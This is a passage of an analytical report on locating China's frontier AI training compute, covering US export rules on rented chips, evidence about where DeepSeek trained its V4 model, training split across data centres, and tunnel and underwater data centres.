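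In early November, before the rule existed, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. Damac, a Dubai company, reportedly provides data-centre infrastructure to Alibaba. The day after the rule took effect, Damac's Malaysian arm gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier.

Suppliers went further than the law required. Nvidia had previously told its customers to keep Chinese companies below half of their business. Its sellers now refuse to supply clouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Nvidia also paused server makers' shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Rental prices for the B300 fell by about 7% in a month as Asian clouds looked for American customers.

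If part of China's frontier training runs in Johor, Washington can therefore interrupt it with a licence decision or a phone call to Oracle. A physical attack would hit Malaysian territory and might damage American property. Beijing has no comparable control over these sites, although it has threatened countermeasures.

How much the rule achieves will depend on enforcement. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, so BIS has to enforce a rule that others wanted more. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Its headline figure of six months would correspond to stopping about half of rented compute.

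People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some smaller cloud providers with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new tenants. If they did, outsiders would probably no longer be able to name the buildings that house those chips.

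## DeepSeek: the attempt to locate one company's chips

Another way to look for China's frontier training is to pick a developer and try to find its chips. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, is the obvious choice because it once described its training hardware openly, which few developers do. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face checked its 4,000 most-downloaded models and found little information about training hardware. Journalists, American officials and independent researchers have also investigated DeepSeek's chips since early 2025, and have learned a good deal about which chips the company uses but much less about where they are.

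### One training run and a whole stock of chips

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The main stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the whole run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek did not say where the cluster was.

A month later, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation: roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 of the slower H20s. That is 24 times the number in the paper. The paper covers a single training run, while SemiAnalysis was estimating everything the company could use, but many readers took one figure as a refutation of the other. The 20,000 H800s and H100s could have supplied V3's chip-hours in six days.

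DeepSeek warned that its cost figure left out earlier research and experiments. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). But even five times V3's chip-hours would keep only about 1,600 chips busy for a year, leaving the rest of SemiAnalysis's 50,000 for other models and for answering users. The two figures are compatible, but the paper doesn't support the larger one.

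Most of the 50,000 chips are H20s, so the total comes to only about 24,500 H100e, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. The chips would need roughly 50 MW of IT power. SemiAnalysis thought that DeepSeek shared them with Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and that they were not all in one place. If they were split among a few halls of 10 or 20 MW each, those halls would be very hard to pick out in satellite images.

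### The official who named Inner Mongolia

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays the allegation that data centres in unspecified countries installed the chips and passed an inspection by the companies that developed the server equipment, and that the servers were then dismantled and shipped to China. The sources were anonymous, and the account didn't name a destination within China.

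On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells and that the chips were "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia", according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). An earlier version of the story, carried by Deccan Herald, has "likely part of a cluster" instead. Both phrases are the reporters' paraphrases, so the official's exact words are not on record. In both versions, the official is definite about the type of chip and hedges only about the location.

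The official offered no evidence and declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond to requests for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to an overly broad idea of national security but neither confirmed nor denied the claim. Near the end of the longer version of its story, Reuters calls the statement the US government's "confirmation" that DeepSeek used the chips at its facility in Inner Mongolia, omitting the earlier "likely".

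Even if the official was right, Inner Mongolia is too large for the claim to identify a site. The city of Ulanqab alone has more than 50 working data centres, and DeepSeek was not publicly known to own any of them. "Its data center" may also have meant a hall rented from a landlord that doesn't name its tenants.

### What the model files reveal

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips from the model. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, two months later than Reuters had expected. Unlike the V3 paper, the accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no section on compute clusters. But the published model files still contained traces of the hardware, as Will DePue showed in November in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

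Before training starts, software fills a model with seemingly random numbers, dividing the job among parallel workers on the chip. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. Training later changes most of the numbers, but some survive, such as those reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data. Anyone who can reconstruct the original sequence can therefore work out the layout of the chip that produced it.

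DePue tested this on real hardware. An H100 reproduced the surviving numbers in V3, and a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he selected from V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, although the chips that generated the starting numbers may not have done the training. As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests, and the public data did not yet include V4-Pro, the larger model, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

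The files don't include a location, but they suggest DeepSeek used more than one type of system. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300. Both types could have been in the same hall, or one could have been in Inner Mongolia and the other in a rented data centre abroad.

DePue estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells over two to three months. The Information reports a similar number of smuggled chips at DeepSeek, about 2,000, but DePue's full range is 750 to 6,000, so the match is weak evidence. At 2.5 H100e per chip and Epoch AI's efficiency for the B300, a cluster of 2,500 would need only 5 or 6 MW and could fit in a small part of almost any large data centre.

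### What the founder reportedly told investors

Liang took questions for about four hours in July 2026, during DeepSeek's first fundraising round with institutional investors. According to a transcript that later spread online, he said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-series chips.

Nobody has publicly authenticated the transcript. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused a follow-on funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that a real conversation got out, but some numbers in the circulating text may still be wrong. Liang was also trying to raise money from the people he was talking to, so he had reason to make the Huawei chips sound useful. And a company may not yet have received all the chips a supplier has allocated to it.

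The numbers are at least consistent. The 16,000 chips would equal about 12,000 H100e if they were all Ascend 910Cs, or about 8,000 if they were from the newer 950 series, and Liang's 4,000 Blackwells would equal 10,000. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio of Ascends to Blackwells reasonable for inference, which depends heavily on memory speed. For frontier training, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, which would make the 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

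That is close to DePue's estimate of what V4-Pro needed, so the fleet's size alone doesn't rule out training the model on it. Cunningham notes that Reuters had reported some use of Ascends in V4's training. But "training" includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and the refinements that follow. He concludes that the Huawei chips could plausibly have served DeepSeek's users and done much of the later training, but that the leak doesn't show they did the pre-training.

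The transcript is even less useful for finding the chips. Cunningham estimates their total power at about 23 MW, about a seventh of Horinger's. The chips could all be in one rented hall or spread over several cities.

### A gigawatt planned for Ulanqab

The first public clue to a DeepSeek site in a named city came from the company's recruiting. In April 2026, it advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab, paying up to 30,000 yuan a month. The hires would manage a data centre project from the start of construction to delivery and operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026).

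A job advertisement is good evidence of a plan because a company has little reason to hire people in a city where it has no business. It also comes from the company itself, unlike most of the evidence about DeepSeek's chips. But these advertisements did not give the data centre's address, capacity or purpose.

In the summer, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted a data centre of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says that part of the site could open in late 2027 or early 2028 and that DeepSeek had not acknowledged the project. Data Center Map's directory entry, *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, lists the site as planned and its exact location as not public.

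Global Times reported in August that DeepSeek had also advertised for an operations and maintenance engineer in Ulanqab. Analysts took this as a hint of the new data centre, but the advertisement appeared more than a year before the earliest reported opening, and a company normally needs such engineers once it has servers to maintain. DeepSeek may have been recruiting early, or it may already have had servers in a rented hall nearby. The second would fit the American official's statement, but the advertisement isn't enough to confirm it.

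Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the site. According to TechNode, DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. At the rates implied by Epoch AI's forecast for the 950-series building at Horinger, the chips would provide about 80,000 H100e and draw 280 MW. Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them, because shortages of advanced memory could limit its 950DT output in 2026 to the low hundreds of thousands, according to Outlook Business's *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*.

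Other reports describe different plans for the chips. According to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026), DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for its V5 model in 2027. *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, a Korean article from OhmyNews, mentions industry talk that pre-training on the 950DT would begin around the end of 2026. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, or it may plan to train on 950s outside Ulanqab. If the Korean article is right, training would have to start at another site, since no part of the Ulanqab site is due to open before late 2027.

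### Why the biggest site may not be the training site

The computing needed to train a model does not depend on how many people later use it. Inference needs more computing with each new user and each longer conversation, so a developer with many users can need far more chips to run its models than to train them.

Demand for DeepSeek's models has grown quickly. In July, OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers, was sending about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models. By the second week of November, it was handling about 8.5 trillion a day for one newer model, V4.1-Flash. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Ascends in the transcript could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the work went to the smaller V4 model. OpenRouter's traffic alone would take up at least half of that capacity, although other companies also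 host DeepSeek's models and may handle some of that traffic. On 16 November, DeepSeek limited free users' conversation length and daily use of the chatbot.

The training cluster could use a tiny fraction of the planned site's power. DePue's 2,500 Blackwells would use about 5 MW, or 0.5% of the planned gigawatt. By Cunningham's ratio, the same run on Ascends would take 20,000 to 25,000 chips and about 40 MW, or 4%. DeepSeek could put such a cluster in Ulanqab, but it could as easily leave it in an older building where the chips already work. A company with smuggled chips also has good reason to keep them out of its most publicised data centre.

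Training and inference sites are not entirely distinct. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model generates many possible answers and other software scores them. Generating the answers takes most of the computing, so inference chips can handle much of this stage. DeepSeek could pre-train a model at one site and refine it at another, in which case both would be training sites.

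### Where did DeepSeek train V4?

The sources below are in order of how directly they bear on where DeepSeek trained V4.

| Source | Place indicated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US official, in Reuters | Inner Mongolia | Anonymous, hedged and without evidence |
| The Information, relayed by Bloomberg | China, after other countries | Unnamed sources; no city or region |
| Job advertisements, in CnTechPost and Global Times | Ulanqab | No mention of V4 or of training |
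| Reports of the gigawatt site, in The Next Web and TechNode | Ulanqab | The site opens after V4's release, reportedly for inference |
| Model files, analysed by Unemployment Labs | None | Identify only the chip that created the starting numbers |
| Leaked transcript, discussed by Cunningham | None | Unauthenticated |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | None | Describes an earlier model |

The most reliable sources, DeepSeek's account of V3 and DePue's tests, are detailed enough for others to check, but neither gives a location. Only one anonymous official links V4's training to a region. DePue's results make the official more credible about the chips, but The Information had already reported the chips two months before the official's statement. The statement added only the location, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

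DeepSeek could have trained V4 at a data centre in Ulanqab, in Horinger or elsewhere in the region. The official's statement and the job advertisements, even taken together, don't establish which. The gigawatt site in Ulanqab can't have been the place, because it didn't exist yet.

Inner Mongolia is still the best single guess. That location would fit the Financial Times report that DeepSeek kept training in China on stockpiled Nvidia chips, although the known stockpile consisted of Hoppers. DePue's evidence leaves open the possibility that DeepSeek rented Blackwells abroad for some or all of V4.

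DePue recovered no hardware traces from V4.1-Flash. A model refined from V4-Flash would probably have inherited its traces, so DeepSeek may have trained V4.1-Flash from scratch with different chips or software, or it may have removed the traces, as the American official had predicted.

More is public about how DeepSeek runs V4.1-Flash. The company announced on 1 December that Ascend 950DTs were already handling large-scale user traffic for the model, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The software it released that day also supports Nvidia's Blackwell-generation SM100 chips. The Ascends can't be at the Ulanqab site, which is unfinished, and no public source has placed them in a particular building.

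## Training one model across several cities

The computing cluster that trained a model such as DeepSeek's V4 is harder to locate if a developer can divide a single training run among data centres in different cities. In December 2025, Chinese state media announced a network that they said linked 40 cities and let data centres 2,000 km apart work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single one. Gizmodo covered the announcement under the headline *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025).

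### A network test and a training claim

The Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation, is a research network where engineers test new networking technology. It passed official acceptance in Nanjing on 3 December 2025. The fullest account is *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The facility has more than 55,000 km of optical links and can carry 128 separate experimental networks at once. It reaches 40 cities, but this doesn't mean that data centres in 40 cities have trained a model together.

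The demonstration that day was a data transfer and involved no training. Engineers sent 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in about 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* puts the speed at close to 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). The newspaper says the same transfer would have taken 699 days on the traditional internet, which implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections.

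The engineers also tested two 50 Gbps channels that day, one with guaranteed bandwidth. When they added competing traffic, the ordinary channel fell below 1 Gbps, while the guaranteed one kept its full speed. This result is more useful than the first because a training run that has to wait for data from another city needs that reliability.

The 98% figure comes from Liu Yunjie, who leads the project. He also said that training a model with about 100 billion parameters takes more than 500,000 steps, each lasting about 16 seconds on the facility. Without the guaranteed bandwidth, competing traffic would add over 20 seconds to each step. At 16 seconds each, 500,000 steps would take 93 days, and another 20 seconds per step would add almost four months. Neither Science and Technology Daily nor Xinhua's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) gives the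 number of chips or reports that anyone finished training such a model.

### Twenty-four chips

A white paper from Liu's laboratory, published four months earlier, probably describes the test behind the claim. 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025) report in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* that they trained a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20s, first in one cluster and then across two, labelled Qingyang and Hangzhou, connected by more than 2,000 km of fibre. In one test they paired Qingyang with a different cluster over a deliberately slow link.

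| Set-up | Seconds per step | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, no guaranteed bandwidth | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, guaranteed bandwidth | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, link limited to 0.4 Gbps | 185.3 | 33% |
| Two sites, sending data while the chips compute | 64.4 | 94% |
| Two sites, about four times as much text per step | 214.8 (one site: 210.4) | 98% |

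The 98% figure was measured, but it is the best of several results and comes from a tiny system, whose 24 chips equal fewer than four H100s. At their fastest, the two sites together processed about 9,800 tokens per second. At that rate, training on two trillion tokens would take six and a half years.

Slow chips also make the network look better. Chips that computed ten times as fast would have a tenth of the time to send the same results, so the link would delay them more. It also isn't certain that Liu was talking about this test. The distance and the percentage match, but none of the white paper's steps took 16 seconds.

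### Trials by China Telecom

The state operator China Telecom has used far more chips over shorter distances. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* describes a trial over 120 km of installed fibre, and its *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* describes one over 500 km. A later peer-reviewed study by researchers from China Telecom and Huawei, *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also used two data centres 120 km apart, possibly the same ones as in the first trial.

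| Trial | Distance | Model size | Chips | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, first trial | 120 km | 175 billion parameters | 1,024 | over 95% |
| Lei and colleagues | 120 km | — | 1,024 | about 97% |
| China Telecom, second trial | 500 km | 177 billion parameters | 1,024 | — |
| 周 and colleagues | over 2,000 km | 101 billion parameters | 24 | 89 to 98% |

周 and colleagues also mention a trial over 1,500 km in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, working with China Telecom and China Unicom, used a mixture of chips. They complain that the industry announces many such trials but discloses few details.

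These results make it fairly certain that two data centres in neighbouring cities can train a large model together with little loss of speed. However, a cluster of 1,024 chips is only half the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3, and splitting the training between two sites would do little to hide it.

### Ways to divide the work

Engineers have three main ways to spread a model over many chips, which differ in how fast a connection they need. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations between chips that must exchange results within microseconds, so the chips have to be in the same server or a tightly connected group of servers.

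Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers among groups of chips. One site computes the first layers and sends its intermediate results to the next site, then starts on the next piece of text while the other site works. 周 and colleagues used this method across their 2,000 km link and put the bandwidth it needs at tens of gigabits per second. Chips can compute something else while the data travels, which reduces the effect of the delay over such a distance.

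In data parallelism, each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the sites exchange gradients and average them so that the copies stay identical. A gradient lists a proposed change to every parameter, so it is as long as the model.

A method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication", makes these exchanges rare. Each site trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far each copy has moved, average the movements and continue from a common model:

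new model = old model − rate × average of (old model − each site's copy)

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the trained model worse. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary data parallelism with DiLoCo at 64 steps between exchanges, using a 14-billion-parameter model on 16 emulated clusters. The DiLoCo model scored 73.4 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 77.1 under ordinary data parallelism, and 64.6 on a test of reading comprehension, compared with 70.3. The improved method the paper proposes recovered more than half of the lost points on both tests.

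### What 100 times fewer exchanges save

A model with 100 billion parameters has to send about 400 gigabytes in each exchange, by Li and colleagues' figures, or four bytes per parameter. A link of 25 Gbps carries that in 128 seconds:

400 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 25 Gbps = 128 seconds

Suppose each training step takes 16 seconds of computing and the chips wait during the exchange. If the sites exchange after every step, 100 steps take four hours, and the chips are idle for almost nine-tenths of that time. If they exchange once in 100 steps, the same work takes 29 minutes. The table gives the share of time the chips spend computing, counting only the time to send the data one way as exchange time.

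| Link | One exchange | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 320 seconds | 5% | 83% |
| 25 Gbps | 128 seconds | 11% | 93% |
| 100 Gbps | 32 seconds | 33% | 98% |
| 800 Gbps | 4 seconds | 80% | over 99% |

Sites that exchange data after every training step need a dedicated high-capacity line like the one China Telecom used in its 120 km trial, but a connection that an ordinary company could rent is enough if they exchange data only rarely.

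Larger models require sending more data. Training Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would require sending 11 terabytes each time the sites synchronize, which takes an hour at 25 Gbps. A developer could reduce this delay by storing each number in fewer bits, or by sending the model in parts while the chips keep computing. Other researchers have built versions of DiLoCo that do one or the other.

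### Nine clusters for 33 days

Li and colleagues trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days. At the peak, they used nine clusters with 10,112 AI chips in total, connected at only 10 to 25 Gbps. The researchers work mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the National University of Defense Technology, a military university.

The clusters synchronised about every two hours. In the slowest ones, sending the model took 195 seconds, merging the updates took 110 and receiving the new version took 135. The total of 440 seconds is 6% of two hours, which matches the overhead that Li and colleagues report and agrees well with the example above.

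The clusters held different chips and ran at different speeds, so Li and colleagues let each one send its update when it was ready. In small tests, a simple version of this method stopped the model from learning properly, so they compared each update with earlier ones and discarded those that looked abnormal. Clusters could also join or leave during the run. One newly built cluster failed 31 times in 33 days, and the others kept training without it.

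This is strong evidence because Li and colleagues describe the method, the failures and the finished model in detail. The nine clusters together equal about 3,300 H100s in rated 16-bit speed. If all nine had run for the full 33 days, they would have supplied 2.6 million H100-hours, close to the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. The real figure must be lower because the number of clusters varied.

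The model trained across nine clusters is still some way from the frontier of 2026. It performed about as well as Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024. DePue estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro used between 7 and 13.5 million H100-hours, roughly three to five times as many as the nine-cluster model. American developers are further ahead. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that the leading training clusters had already reached 100,000 chips that year.

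The technical gap may close quickly. Lockwood notes in *Multicluster training* that Nvidia has been adding support for connections between data centres to its standard communication software, and takes this as a sign that the technique is becoming mainstream. Li and colleagues found that their coordinating servers were idle more than 95% of the time, so the servers could have handled more clusters. But nobody has publicly shown that the method works as well with ten times the computing power, and the losses in the 14-billion-parameter test are a reason for caution.

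### Reinforcement learning is easier to split

Reinforcement learning needs less coordination between sites. Most of the work is generating answers, which each site can do on its own once it has a recent copy of the model. The site then sends back text, which is far smaller than a set of gradients. A hundred thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, come to 4 gigabytes, which takes just over a second to send at 25 Gbps.

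The answering sites still need new copies of the model from time to time, but the traffic is mostly in one direction, and a site can keep working with a slightly old copy. If one site drops out, the others can continue, though together they produce fewer answers. A developer could therefore spread much of this stage over many small sites.

### A national network mostly sends whole jobs

China also has official plans to connect its data centres. Hanso describes the hubs of the East Data West Computing plan as the basis of a "nationally integrated compute network". In late 2023, the government issued instructions for experiments in linking data centres with different owners, chips and locations.

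Such a network is mainly meant to match jobs with free chips. An expert quoted by China Daily (2026) said it makes sure that "every computing task finds the most suitable lane". A task sent to one data centre runs entirely there, however many cities the network covers. 周 and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, most so-called scheduling platforms were online shops or brokers for computing time, and China's computing power was still split into many small pools rather than combined into one large one.

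National networks can also concentrate chips at one site. In April 2026, the national supercomputing network's core node in Zhengzhou doubled its stock to 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). That is about six times as many as the nine clusters had combined.

### What splitting does to a search

Spreading a training run over several sites makes each site smaller. At Horinger's rate of about 1,500 watts per chip, the smallest of the nine clusters would need 0.7 MW and the largest 3.3 MW. No one would find such sites by looking for large cooling plants. But even if Li and colleagues had put all 10,112 chips in one hall, the hall would have needed only about 15 MW and would still have been hard to find.

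The difference is greater for bigger runs. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips would draw about 150 MW, almost as much as the Huawei buildings now operating at Horinger, and Epoch AI would have a fair chance of noticing it. Split across ten 15 MW sites, the same chips could fit into existing data centres. An outsider would have to identify the tenant at ten sites instead of one, and overlooking one hall could mean missing a tenth of the run.

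With data parallelism or DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model and the extra numbers that training requires. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1,600 gigabytes, which would fill at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 560 of these chips. Half-empty local computing centres with a few hundred mismatched chips are therefore poorly suited to training the largest models, though they could help train smaller ones.

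Using more sites also leaves more traces. Someone has to arrange the connections, keep the software identical, distribute the training data and repair machines in several places, often while dealing with several landlords. Each contract or tender could become public, and one site's documents may reveal the others. 周 and colleagues expect developers of large general models to use no more than three data centres for a training run, because each additional one complicates the system.

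The data traffic also has a recognisable pattern. One of Li and colleagues' servers was quiet for most of a six-hour record, with bursts of up to 16.4 Gbps roughly every two hours. A network operator might notice this, but it isn't visible in satellite images. Low-communication methods also remove the most obvious clue, a special line between the sites, because a run that needs only 25 Gbps doesn't require one.

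A published paper about a training run may not say where the clusters are. The main text of *Di-PS* lists the number of chips in every cluster, their speed and how often they broke down, but doesn't name any of the cities.

### Shortage or protection?

周 and colleagues describe China's advanced AI compute as scarce because of export controls, mixed because there are many competing Chinese chip designs, and scattered because local governments spread the chips among their own projects. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends large-scale cooperation between sites to overcome the lack of computing power at any single one. None of these sources gives protection from attack as a reason for spreading training.

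Li and colleagues give similar reasons. Large clusters of identical chips are rare, power and cooling limit what fits into one data centre, and ten clusters of 1,000 chips need 40% fewer network switches than one cluster of 10,000. They also say smaller clusters reduce the risk of a large power failure, but they mean ordinary breakdowns. American developers looked at training across several sites for comparable reasons. Patel and colleagues list construction times, permits, regulations and power supply.

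The best evidence against a protective motive is that, according to 周 and colleagues, developers of large general models want all their chips in one machine room. If that is impossible, they prefer to move the servers to the nearest suitable building in the same city, and they would not choose distant sites or different chips without a good reason. The white paper's own system is meant for companies that want to adapt an existing model using a few dozen chips for a few days.

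All of this evidence comes from engineers who publish their work. A military planner protecting a training run would have no reason to explain it in a conference paper, so the public record can't rule out a secret programme. If a developer spread a run across several cities to save money, it would also be just as hard to locate as one spread out for protection.

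## Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou and other protected sites

A developer could put a training cluster inside a hill to protect it. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has had a data centre inside one since 2018. The site, called Qixing ("Seven Stars"), is in the Gui'an New Area of Guizhou, one of the eight official hubs.

### What Tencent built

Tencent's Guizhou data centre began trial operation on 28 May 2018, according to TechNode (2018). The site covers about 50 hectares, but the tunnels have only a little over 3 hectares of floor space. DatacenterDynamics reports that Tencent combined new excavations with natural caves in a hill 100 metres high. State television showed five entrances, each about 15 metres high and divided into two floors.

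Published figures for the tunnels' capacity differ by a factor of six. Zhang, in *Small and Close or Big and Far Away*, puts 300,000 servers in the tunnels. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) gives 300,000 as the capacity of the whole site, with one-sixth of the servers, or 50,000, in the tunnels. Xinhua's version is probably right, because Deng, in *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*, gives "tens of thousands" for the tunnels, and the site also has ordinary halls outside the hill.

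Outside air can cool the tunnels for about 70% of the year. The contractor Vertiv installed evaporative coolers that pass heat to the outside air without letting it mix with the air around the servers. Government inspectors found that the site used about 10% more electricity than its computing equipment alone, compared with an average of 73% more at new Chinese data centres.

Tencent's reasons for the design included the cool surroundings and safety. Its founder, Pony Ma, said the company was building China's safest data centre for its "most vital data". Vertiv's *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, a case study for prospective customers, advertises "high concealment, high protection, high security" and says the site meets a high national standard for civil defence. Large metal gates close the entrances, and a security system monitors for drones.

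### Do the tunnels hold training chips?

Tencent, Vertiv and Xinhua describe the tunnels as a place to store data, and none of them mentions AI chips for training. They mention AI only in connection with the facial-recognition cameras and security robots. Tencent's announcement of an "AI factory" in Guizhou on 1 April 2018 was an April Fool's joke about using facial recognition on geese.

The number of servers can make the site's AI compute seem larger than it is. An experimental Microsoft data centre from 2018 had 864 ordinary servers and drew 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server. At that rate, 50,000 servers would need 14 megawatts. The same number of AI servers with eight Ascend chips each would need about 600 megawatts, more than three times the current power of Huawei's Horinger campus. Tencent is very unlikely to have designed its tunnels for such a load in 2018.

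Tencent could have replaced some of the servers since then. Vertiv says its air conditioners can cool high-density cabinets, though it gives no figure. With 14 MW of Ascend 910Cs, the tunnels would hold about 6,700 H100e, well over three times the compute of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. So they may be big enough for a useful training cluster, but there is no public evidence that they hold one.

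Tencent has used the AI label for a different site, in Shanghai's Songjiang district. Yicai Global (2023) reported that the company was building the Yangtze River Delta Artificial Intelligence Advanced Computing Center there, with at least 10,000 servers already running. The center's stated purposes were cloud services such as messaging and image processing, so its name is weak evidence that Tencent trains AI models there.

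### Data centres under the sea

China also has two commercial data centres in the sea, both run by a subsidiary of Highlander. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes the one off Hainan as two steel vessels about 35 metres underwater, each holding about 400 servers. Highlander hasn't disclosed the chips, and the total power is unclear. Highlander plans to expand the site to 100 vessels with a total of 2 exaflops. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, the finished site would equal only about 2,000 H100s.

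The Shanghai site is larger, and it does have AI chips. The Indian Express' *How China built world’s first wind-powered underwater data centre off Shanghai* reports that China Telecom has installed clusters of GPUs there. It gives the total capacity as 24 MW, but Teague and colleagues found that only 2.3 MW was running when the site opened in May 2026.

TechRadar's *China unveils 'world's first' underwater data center* says the site has nearly 2,000 "AI servers". Its 2.3 MW would give each server about 1,150 watts, less than one Ascend chip and its share of the server need, so most of them must be ordinary servers or switched off.

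| Site | Setting | Power | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Qixing, Guizhou | Tunnels and surface halls | Not published; perhaps 14 MW in the tunnels | None documented |
| Highlander, Hainan | Seabed | Not published | Chips undisclosed |
| Highlander, Shanghai | Partly submerged | 2.3 MW running, 24 MW planned | At most about 1,100 H100e at Horinger's rate |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Surface | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e |
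| Huawei Horinger | Surface | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Surface | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e |

Even at its full 24 MW, the Shanghai site would have only about a seventh of Horinger's compute. The three surface campuses hold nearly all the AI compute in the table, but analysts found them by methods that work best for surface sites.

Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could hide a much larger cluster, equivalent to 100,000 H100s, on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a connector or cleaning a fibre, which they can't do inside a sealed vessel.

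Building the site would also attract attention. It would take 75 to 100 vessels of 2 MW each, and only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could hide a cluster more easily underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. This engineering judgement isn't evidence that China has done either.

### Where 100 megawatts of heat can go

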